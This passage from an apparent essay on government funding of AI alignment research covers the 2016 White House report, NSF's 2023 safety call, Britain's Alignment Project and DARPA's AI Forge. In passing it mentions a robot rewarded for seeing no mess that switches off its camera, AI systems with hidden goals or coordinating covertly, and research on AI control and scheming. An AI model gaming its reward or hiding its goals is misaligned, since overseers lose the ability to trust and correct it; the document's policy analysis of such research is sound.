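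These officials knew about alignment research. OSTP had co-hosted a workshop on safety and control in Pittsburgh, where Dario Amodei, first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, spoke. That paper illustrates several alignment problems with a cleaning robot, which might switch off its own camera if it were rewarded for seeing no mess. The Council quoted the paper's list of five such problems at length and said researchers were making slow progress on them.

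The Council's doubts were about timing. It defined general AI as a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, and agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that nobody would build one for decades at least. The covering letter described general AI as very unlikely within 20 years. Yet the Council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought general AI at least 50% likely by 2040, 24 years away. Someone who held that view would hardly have called it very unlikely by 2036. The Council considered such forecasts highly uncertain and sided with the more sceptical experts.

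It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy", because the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It recommended that the government address existing security, privacy and safety problems, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. An official who accepted this had little reason to set up a separate alignment programme, since work on existing systems would prepare the country for later ones.

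Critch had argued against this view in his response. He agreed that some long-term problems had simpler versions in current systems, but thought that others would not appear until AI was far more capable. His example was a group of AI systems that coordinate with or threaten one another without communicating, by simulating each other or proving theorems about each other's behaviour. Researchers who studied only existing products would never encounter this. Leech's estimate of the academic contribution depended on how the same disagreement was settled.

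Alignment researchers could make little use of the Council's recommendations. The Council recommended more federal money for basic and long-term AI research, on the grounds that companies underinvest in it, but this meant AI research in general. The chapter on fairness and safety ended with four recommendations, none of which was for an agency to fund safety research. Two concerned the fair use of AI in decisions about individuals, one was for universities to teach ethics, and the fourth was for AI and safety professionals to work towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering".

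President Obama took a similar position in a *Wired* interview quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. He said that general AI was still a reasonably long way off and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. He thought it prudent to watch for signs of progress, and he expected later generations to see general AI coming and work out what to do.

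MIRI called the Council's report very promising and its recommendations on general AI reasonable. For a small field used to ridicule, a serious discussion by the White House was an achievement in itself. But MIRI's praise also fits its own submission, since the report offered some of the encouragement MIRI had asked for.

### Research plans without a budget

Alongside its report, the government published *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. The plan set objectives for all federally funded AI research and focused particularly on areas that industry was unlikely to address. According to IAPP's *White House releases strategic plan for AI research and development*, one of its seven strategies was to ensure the safety and security of AI systems.

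The safety strategy went further than the Council's report. One part, titled "Achieving long-term AI safety and value alignment", dealt with systems that might eventually rewrite and improve their own software. It called for research on ways for a system to learn its users' goals, ways to confine a system during testing, and checks that its behaviour still matched its designers' original aims. This is alignment in the narrow sense, and a researcher at MIRI or FHI could have quoted it in a grant proposal.

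However, the plan set priorities without providing money for them. Each agency chose what to fund from its own budget, and some parts of the safety strategy received much more funding than others.

| Part of the safety strategy | Closest dedicated programme before 2023 |
|---|---|
| Explaining how systems reach their results | DARPA's Explainable AI, from 2017 |
| Verifying and validating systems | DARPA's Assured Autonomy, announced in 2017 |
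| Securing systems against attack | DARPA's GARD, from 2019 |
| Long-term safety and value alignment | None |

The plan may not have caused the three DARPA programmes, since officials may have been describing work that the agency already intended to fund. But the plan gave alignment the same official endorsement as the neighbouring topics, and agencies spent tens of millions of dollars on those topics. This contrast with alignment is the best evidence that agencies were unreceptive to it.

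NSF also created a programme on a new topic with a private partner in 2019, when it joined with Amazon to fund research on fairness in AI. Each planned to contribute up to $10 million over three years, so no rule against sharing costs with a donor prevented NSF from creating a safety programme at that time.

The government had a chance to change its priorities when it revised the plan. It held a month-long consultation in autumn 2018, according to NITRD's *AI RFI Responses 2018* (2018), and published the new version in June 2019. *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020), from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, reports that the update kept most of the 2016 text and added an eighth strategy on partnerships between government and industry. By the time of the update, a presidential order already required agencies to prioritize AI research in their annual budgets, according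 to the *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2019). That order applied to AI as a whole, so an agency could comply by funding work unrelated to alignment, such as crop forecasting.

The government thus listed long-term safety as a priority for years without having a programme for it. In March 2022 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, sent OSTP comments on AI. GCRI (2022) quoted the 2016 plan's statement that value alignment "remains an open research area" and agreed that the area was important.

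A more charitable explanation for the gap is that an agency planning a programme needs enough researchers to compete for the money, and the other topics had them. Goodfellow could point officials to five papers on tricking machine learning systems, and verification was an old field with its own community. Alignment had very few professors, so a cautious official might have concluded that a call for proposals would attract few good ones. But the strong response to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition was an encouraging precedent.

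### How disbelief reaches a funding decision

The agencies could leave alignment unfunded even if no official opposed it. Doubts among computer scientists could affect the choice of topics, programme officers' judgement and reviewers' scores.

The two main AI societies expressed those doubts in their responses to OSTP. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), with over 3,000 members, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical of Bostrom's account of superintelligent AI. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest computing society, thought such systems were decades away and might never exist. It blamed the media for featuring celebrities who were not experts. Both societies worried that exaggerated fears would harm AI research.

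These views mattered because agencies relied on the same community for advice. AAAI and the Computing Community Consortium, which brings computer scientists together to propose research directions, co-hosted one of OSTP's five workshops in 2016. Workshops like these help officials decide which subjects are ready for a programme. If most participants regard a problem as science fiction, they are unlikely to recommend research on it, and officials may never have to reject it.

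Peer review draws on the same people. The Association for Computing Machinery's group asked for long-term grants chosen through an "NSF-like review process that utilizes AI experts". This was sensible for most of AI, but it meant that the reviewers of alignment proposals would often come from a profession whose leaders thought the problem remote. A reviewer could admire a proposal's mathematics and still give it a low score for its benefits to society because the danger seemed imaginary.

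A few sceptical reviewers can have a large effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that NSF sends each proposal to three reviewers, that 30% of potential reviewers are sceptical of alignment, and that a proposal needs an average score of 4.2 out of 5 to win funding. The chance that at least one of the three is a sceptic is 66% (1 − 0.7³). If the other two each give 4.5 and the sceptic gives 3, the average is 4.0 and the proposal falls short. About two-thirds of strong alignment proposals would therefore score below the threshold, even though most potential reviewers were not sceptical. A programme officer could still overrule the reviewers.

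#### How reviewers treat unfamiliar work

Research on other subjects suggests that reviewers penalise novelty even when they have no objection to the topic. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment at a medical school in which 142 experts each scored 15 randomly assigned short research proposals without knowing who had written them. The experts gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, meaning those with very unusual combinations of medical subject terms. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own specialities.

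The second result complicates the case against the agencies. A panel of alignment researchers might not have been generous either, because specialists can be strict with work they know well. Commenters on the 2022 NSF campaign also disagreed sharply about which alignment research was worth funding.

Proposals that combine several disciplines face a similar disadvantage. In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) examined more than 18,000 applications to the Australian Research Council over five years and found that the more widely a proposal ranged across distant fields, the less likely it was to be funded. FHI's work drew on philosophy, mathematics and computer science, and MIRI's combined logic with decision theory, so both would probably have faced this problem even with reviewers who took superintelligence seriously.

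Neither study covered AI or a US government agency, and novelty in medicine may differ from novelty in computer science. The studies make it plausible that alignment proposals would have scored below average, but they don't show by how much.

Goodfellow gave the closest account from inside AI. He wrote that researchers who studied the security of machine learning struggled because machine learning funders and journals classed their work as security research, while security funders and journals classed it as machine learning. He blamed the way agencies sorted proposals and did not accuse anyone of disbelief. DARPA largely solved this problem for machine learning security within about three years by creating a programme for it. Alignment had the same classification problem but never got such a programme.

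#### Where the societies were sympathetic

The societies' scepticism had limits. AAAI said research to make AI methods safer was urgently needed, and asked the government to create and fund a discipline of AI safety engineering. It wanted systems to act consistently with the values of their users and society, and acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to build moral principles into machines. The Association for Computing Machinery's group called research on creating reliable AI systems underexplored.

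Companies drew the same distinction. Google thought society had many research questions to answer before the more hypothetical ones, but it endorsed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which its staff had helped write. X also accepted the paper's list of problems. Even the US Chamber of Commerce, which dismissed fears of rogue AI as a misunderstanding, supported government funding of basic research into safety.

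Many of the agencies' advisers and reviewers therefore rejected the prediction of superintelligence while accepting some of the research that alignment groups proposed. A project on overseeing a robot that people can check only occasionally could appeal to both sides, but one on how superintelligent agents might reason about one another's code probably could not. Disbelief in that prediction would have hurt MIRI's theoretical work much more than the machine learning research that Open Philanthropy paid professors to do in 2022.

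The agencies' low interest may also explain part of the shortage of eligible researchers. The Association for Computing Machinery's group told OSTP that universities often consider the money available in different areas when they decide which faculty to hire. AAAI added that new professors needed federal grants to succeed.

### Whether agencies refused alignment proposals

The main objection to blaming the agencies is that researchers could apply to NSF without a dedicated call, through its general programmes or for a small EAGER grant. From October 2016 they could also cite the government's own plan to argue for alignment research. If alignment researchers rarely applied, the agencies had few chances to turn them down.

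NSF does not publish its rejections, but applicants can disclose them, and alignment researchers discussed their funding at length on public forums. Nobody appears to have posted a first-hand account of NSF or DARPA rejecting an alignment proposal before 2023. The 2016 responses from MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and OpenAI do not mention a rejection either, although a recent one would have strengthened their case. NSF did reject AI safety as a Convergence Accelerator topic, but that was not a decision about a particular research project.

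The strength of this silence as evidence depends on how often rejected applicants speak up. If one in twenty would mention a refusal in public, and agencies had refused 66 alignment proposals between 2016 and 2022, the chance of no public account would be about 3% (0.95⁶⁶). With only nine refusals, it would be 63%. The silence therefore suggests that there were few applications, unless researchers were much more private about refusals than this example assumes. Professors may well have been, since they have less to gain than forum commenters from publicizing a rejection.

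The small number of applications doesn't show that the agencies were receptive, since researchers who had read the Council's report or heard their colleagues laugh at superintelligence could reasonably have expected rejection. But the official signals were mixed enough to justify applying, at least for work on near-term versions of the problem. The plan named value alignment, AAAI wanted money for safety engineering, and the Council had quoted alignment researchers approvingly.

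Some researchers may have won grants for alignment work by calling it something else. Rewording a proposal would have been easy, because much alignment research also makes ordinary systems more reliable. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* showed how to describe the subject without mentioning superintelligence, and its warm reception in 2016 suggests that this approach appealed to officials and companies. But there is no known first-hand account of an alignment researcher disguising a proposal to win a US grant.

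The closest documented cases of alignment research funded in disguise are two European grants to FHI, but neither grant qualifies. For the first, on human enhancement, FHI changed the research itself because it needed money. For the second, Bostrom openly named machine intelligence.

If researchers won government grants by describing alignment work in other terms, the count of alignment grants is too low. It would also suggest that agencies were willing to fund the research but unreceptive to the reasons for doing it. Someone with access to the full proposals could check them for alignment aims that the published abstracts leave out.

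## Who applied when dedicated calls were issued

From 2023, governments issued calls with money set aside for AI safety. These calls should have attracted few applications if researchers' choices had been the main limit on government funding, and many if the agencies had been. Applicants were plentiful, but many of the winners came from outside the alignment field, and the first American call paid for very little alignment research.

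The outsiders complicate the test. If many of them applied, a call could have raised government spending on alignment even if the people already working on it didn't want government money.

### NSF's 2023 call

NSF issued its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* call on 27 February 2023, three months after the launch of ChatGPT and after a year of negotiation. The call offered $10 million a year for two years, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million of the $20 million, and NSF presumably provided the rest. NSF ran the reviews and chose the winners. Open Philanthropy could watch the process and read unsigned reviews but had no say in the awards.

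A learning-enabled system is any system that uses machine learning, such as a self-driving car or a medical tool. NSF wanted research that would make such systems withstand extreme events and detect when they behaved unsafely. It also invited work on reverse-engineering the internal logic of trained models. Its examples of undesirable behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to a definition of misalignment. Alignment researchers could therefore have applied without disguising their subject.

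NSF excluded three kinds of work:

- research on learning systems that did not also focus on their safety
- projects that would make systems safer mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy
- research on securing systems against adversaries

The second exclusion partly addressed the fear, voiced in the 2022 forum debate, that grants would go to relabelled work. But it was fairly narrow, because a project that gave new insight into how models work could qualify even if the insight proved more useful for making them capable than for making them safe. The third exclusion ruled out the subject of DARPA's GARD programme.

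NSF's other requirements suited engineers better than alignment researchers. Each proposal had to define safety precisely for the whole system, state the assumptions about its surroundings under which it would be safe, and include a plan to test the result. The larger projects also had to run experiments on a real system. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked any of the required sections. An engineer building a delivery robot could meet these requirements, but an alignment researcher still had no agreed way to write such a definition of safety, and in 2023 probably had no model with hidden goals to test.

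Only American universities and nonprofit research organisations could apply, which excluded companies, foreign institutions and people working alone. A nonprofit such as MIRI could have applied. NSF set no limit on proposals per organisation and offered up to $800,000 over three years for smaller projects and up to $1.5 million over four years for larger ones.

#### Who won

NSF announced 11 first-round projects worth $10.9 million. The table sorts them by their main subject.

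| Subject | Projects | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and other autonomous machines | 6 | Princeton; Pennsylvania; Pennsylvania with Berkeley; Illinois with South Carolina; Virginia; Nebraska with Augusta |
| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard; UCLA with Illinois |
| Power grids | 1 | Virginia Tech with Berkeley |
| Theory of learning by trial and error | 1 | Michigan with Arizona State and Ohio State |
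| Recognising unfamiliar data | 1 | Wisconsin |

Most of these projects are about machines that might fail in conditions their designers did not foresee. The Virginia team planned to test self-driving software in rare but realistic scenarios and fix the failures. The description of the Nebraska project, *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, lists collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians as the hazards to avoid.

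One of the Pennsylvania projects shows how far such work can be from alignment. Nikolai Matni and George Pappas planned to train a four-legged robot for search and rescue, send it into unpredictable terrain, and use its failures to improve the next version. A slip on a patch of oil would be more informative than hours of walking on flat ground. "I'm okay with losing a few robots," Matni told Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*. This is a sensible way to build a robot, but it depends on noticing the failures and surviving them. Alignment researchers worry about systems capable enough to hide a failure or make it irreversible.

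Only the two projects on generative AI come close to alignment in the narrow sense. The Harvard team wanted mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour in the near and long term. The UCLA and Illinois team proposed algorithms to check and enforce limits on what AI systems generate, and hoped, among other things, to align the systems with human values. If each project received the average award of about $1 million, the two together received about $2 million over three or four years, or $500,000 to $700,000 a year. That would be a large addition to the $1 million a year that governments may have been spending on alignment before, though $2 million is a small part of the $10.9 million round.

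No organisation dedicated to alignment appears among the winners. Berkeley, the home of Stuart Russell's centre, took part in two projects, but one was about power grids and the other about robots. In its announcement, NSF named the universities but not the investigators, so members of the alignment community may have belonged to some of the teams. Judging by the projects' subjects, probably no more than two of the 11 came from that community.

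#### How many applied

NSF's announcements do not give the number of proposals. Michael Littman, who directed one of the three NSF divisions behind the programme, told Federal News Network that the programme had received "what appear to be some really fantastic proposals". The 11 awards would imply about 46 proposals at the computing directorate's usual success rate of 24%, or 110 at a rate of 10%.

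The awards suggest that good proposals were not scarce. NSF had expected to make nine awards and spend $10 million in the first year, and it exceeded both figures. If it had received too few fundable proposals, it would more likely have held money back for the second deadline.

The near absence of alignment projects is harder to interpret, because reviewers chose the winners. If five alignment researchers had applied, each with a 24% chance of winning, there would be a 25% chance that none of them won (0.76⁵). With 20 applicants, it would be less than 1%. So either few alignment researchers applied, or their proposals did worse than average under rules written for other kinds of work. Only NSF's records of declined proposals could show which.

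The known awards from the second round look similar. CPS-VO, a site for researchers who work on computer-controlled physical systems, lists two grants that began in October 2024 and carry the programme's label. A Purdue team is testing and repairing the software of autonomous vehicles, and a Georgia Tech team is combining two approaches to machine learning for control. The site would be unlikely to list a project on language models, so these two grants are not a fair sample of the round. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page now marks the programme as archived.

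Within months of the call's announcement, American universities had enough researchers to use up $10 million a year for AI safety, which counts against the idea that nobody would apply. But most of these researchers worked on robots and vehicles, and their colleagues had been winning federal grants for such research for years. An agency that wanted alignment research would have had to ask for it more specifically.

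### Britain's Alignment Project

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project, a call specifically for alignment research. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The project covered two questions from the UK institute's research agenda, which were how to design AI systems that do not attempt actions that endanger everyone's security, and how to stop systems from carrying out such actions even when they try. Both concern the behaviour of a system with the wrong goals, so the project fits the narrow definition of alignment much better than NSF's call did.

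According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. New partners raised total funding from £15 million to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project.

The number of institutions matters as much as the number of applications. Even if 100 organisations worldwide had been dedicated to alignment and all had applied, more than three-quarters of the 466 institutions that applied would not have been dedicated to alignment.

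#### How much effort an application took

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* first required an expression of interest, with at most 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and 200 on the budget, so the 800 applications were not necessarily finished research proposals. An applicant could have written an expression of interest in a day or two. The 2015 competition had a similarly light first stage.

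The 101 shortlisted applicants spent about four weeks on a full application, with help from a researcher the institute assigned to them. That figure is a better guide to the number of serious proposals, but the institute set it by deciding whom to invite, so more people were probably willing to write a full application.

Eligibility rules were looser than NSF's. Universities, nonprofits and companies anywhere in the world could apply. The guidance mentions independent researchers as possible recipients, but the application form required the name of an organisation, so they still had to find or register one.

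#### Who the winners were

The institute set out to attract newcomers, including people who were "just beginning to explore" the subject. It arranged its research agenda by academic discipline so that specialists could go straight to the relevant questions, and it deliberately favoured areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. The design of the call therefore partly explains why a large share of the applicants were outsiders.

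Several of the winners are established academics from other fields. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information shape behaviour. Their project covers, among other things, how designers could influence an AI system by choosing what it remembers and forgets. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to steer a model towards safer results.

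Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more projects. Ben Van Roy plans to model mathematically how training could produce a misaligned system that poses catastrophic risk. John Duchi, a statistician, leads a project with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari on what data a system needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences. Before 2023, research on subjects like these came mainly from the small field dedicated to alignment.

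People who already worried about advanced AI also won grants. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, received one for an AI system that proposes hypotheses and checks them in plain language. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, in the hope that it will have no hidden agenda. UK AISI's listed advisers were also mixed, including Buck Shlegeris, who runs the alignment nonprofit Redwood Research, and university professors of computer science and psychology. An alignment proposal was less likely to meet a skeptical reader among them than on an ordinary panel of computer scientists.

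#### Public and private money in the fund

The Alignment Project combined government money with contributions from companies and other donors, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth of the total. This mix might have made the fund more acceptable to researchers who distrusted government and less acceptable to those who distrusted AI companies.

Even the original £15 million, about $20 million at the time, was large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded around $12 million of technical work on alignment and oversight in the previous year. That category is narrower than the AI safety totals donors usually report, but the comparison means that a government-led fund had become a serious alternative to the largest private donor.

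UK AISI at first promised that a second round would open in summer 2026. By August, its *The Alignment Project* page described applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The page gives no reason, but the institute had turned down more than 700 applications in the first round, so the limit in this case came from the funder and can hardly have been a lack of interest.

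Britain also issued calls on related subjects. UK AISI's *Grants* page describes a Challenge Fund that opened in March 2025 and offered up to £200,000 per project for work on problems such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI. An earlier scheme paid for 20 projects on how AI could disrupt systems that society relies on, such as financial markets and energy grids. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists the teams working on Safeguarded AI, a programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). They include specialists in formal verification and in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Mathematicians and software engineers were evidently willing to take public money for work on safe AI when an agency offered it.

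### AI Forge

In June 2026, DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge, a joint programme for universities. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) divides the research into three areas: interpretability, robustness against attack, and AI control. The control research is meant partly to prepare for keeping "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". This is one of the clearest statements of the alignment problem in an American funding programme, although AI Forge's purpose is national security.

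The agencies began by asking universities what they could do. The request, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), gave them three weeks to respond. Each university could send only one response, and a senior official such as the provost had to authorise it. DARPA reports nearly 130 responses on its *AI Forge* page. This figure counts interested universities rather than interested researchers, and responding did not commit anyone to submitting a proposal. Still, writing a document of up to eight pages and getting it approved within three weeks took some effort.

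The rules for actual funding are strict. According to AI Forge, whose forum site publishes them, these are the main conditions:

| Condition | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may apply | American universities and military academies |
| Lead investigators | Citizens or permanent residents only |
| Applications | One per university in each cycle |
| Budget | Up to $1.5 million in the first cycle |
| Length | 12 months |

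An alignment nonprofit cannot lead a project, though a university may be able to include it as a partner. A professor on a temporary visa cannot lead a project either. A university with five good alignment teams must choose among them, so the number of applications will understate the number of willing researchers. The agencies set these restrictions, which would have kept MIRI from leading a project in 2018 whatever its staff thought of government money.

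The alignment community has at least heard about the programme. A LessWrong post, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, shared the launch to "help spread the word" and called the programme a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use. In January 2022, some members of the same community argued that a much smaller NSF programme would do harm. One post does not establish that opinion has changed, but openly recruiting for a military research agency is very different from those objections.

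### Growth outside the dedicated organisations

The research literature also grew mostly outside the old alignment field. The table shows the number of AI safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
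| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% |

In 2019, five of the nine papers had a known link to a safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did. The number of papers without a known link rose from 4 to 804, which accounts for about 85% of the growth in papers.

These figures have weaknesses. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, and its safety category is broader than alignment. Interpretability is the largest topic, and many of the other papers are about attacks on models and defences against them. Only 34 of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019 are mainly about scheming and deception. The search for links used a fixed list of organisations and covered only certain parts of each paper, so it will have missed some. Even if it had missed half the links in 2026, so that 300 papers had a link and 654 did not, outsiders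 would still account for more than two-thirds of the increase.

Dedicated public calls cannot have caused much of this growth, because the biggest proportional jump came between 2023 and 2024, when the winners of NSF's first round had barely started work. Academics moved into the subject before governments offered much money for it, because they now had capable language models to study and the topic no longer carried the stigma that David Krueger described. Researchers who had already changed subject for those reasons would then have been obvious applicants to a public fund.

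### Reading later demand back to 2018

The 800 applications of 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how many a similar call would have received before ChatGPT. A simple way to adjust for the growth of the field is to assume that applications rise in proportion to safety papers:

earlier applications = 800 × safety papers in the earlier year ÷ 744

This gives about 10 applications for 2019 and 52 for 2022. On those figures, a call in 2019 might have been hard to fill.

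The formula's estimate is probably too low, because a call also attracts people who have published nothing on the subject. The 2015 competition drew about 300 applications, perhaps 50 of them on alignment, when the field was even smaller. It is better evidence about the years before 2023 because it needs no correction for ChatGPT.

The surplus of private money had also ended with FTX's collapse. Some of the 800 applicants may have applied to the British fund because private money was harder to get, and would not have done so four years earlier. The fund would then have drawn more applications than an agency would have during the surplus, even if researchers' opinions of government had not changed.

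Some projects could not have existed in 2018 in anything like their present form. LawZero's system tracks how trustworthy its web sources are, and Silverstein and Ganguli plan to change a component of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, introduced only in 2017. Other projects needed no new technology, since an economist could have studied incentives for AI systems in 2018 and a mathematician could have modelled how training goes wrong.

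#### What can still be read back

ChatGPT hardly changed the supply of robotics and control engineers. NSF's first deadline came six months after ChatGPT's launch, too soon for anyone to have become an expert on safe robots in that time. The winners used methods that DARPA's Assured Autonomy program had been funding since about 2018. A call with the same wording in 2018 would very probably have attracted enough competent applicants from American universities, and most of its money would have gone to trustworthy AI research.

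For alignment in the narrow sense, responses to later calls can show who would have been eligible for funding before 2023, but not who would have been willing to apply. Universities already employed many economists, statisticians and computer scientists who had the right skills and could apply for grants. A shortage of eligible people in the dedicated field therefore did not rule out government funding, provided that an agency could interest some of the others. How many would have taken the risk is unknown. In 2018 an economist who proposed to work on catastrophic misalignment might have had to explain the choice to sceptical colleagues, whereas in 2025 the same economist could point to a government institute that had asked for the work.

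A call's wording also probably affects who applies in any year. NSF asked for guarantees about whole systems and received mostly proposals on robots, vehicles and grids. The British institute asked how to handle AI systems that might act against people's interests, and it funded economists and statisticians to study that. The two calls also differed in date, reviewers and eligible countries, so wording cannot explain the whole difference in response. In the 2015 competition, however, established professors mostly proposed work on reliability when the call allowed it, which also suggests that wording matters.

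The later calls provide almost no test of whether researchers already in the alignment community chose not to seek government money, because neither NSF nor the British institute has published a breakdown of applicants by their earlier ties to that community. In 2025, 466 institutions applied to the Alignment Project, and that same year SamuelK complained that the community's own organisations were not applying for European money. Both could easily be true, since outsiders can fill a public programme while many of the people who have worked on the problem longest still rely on donors.
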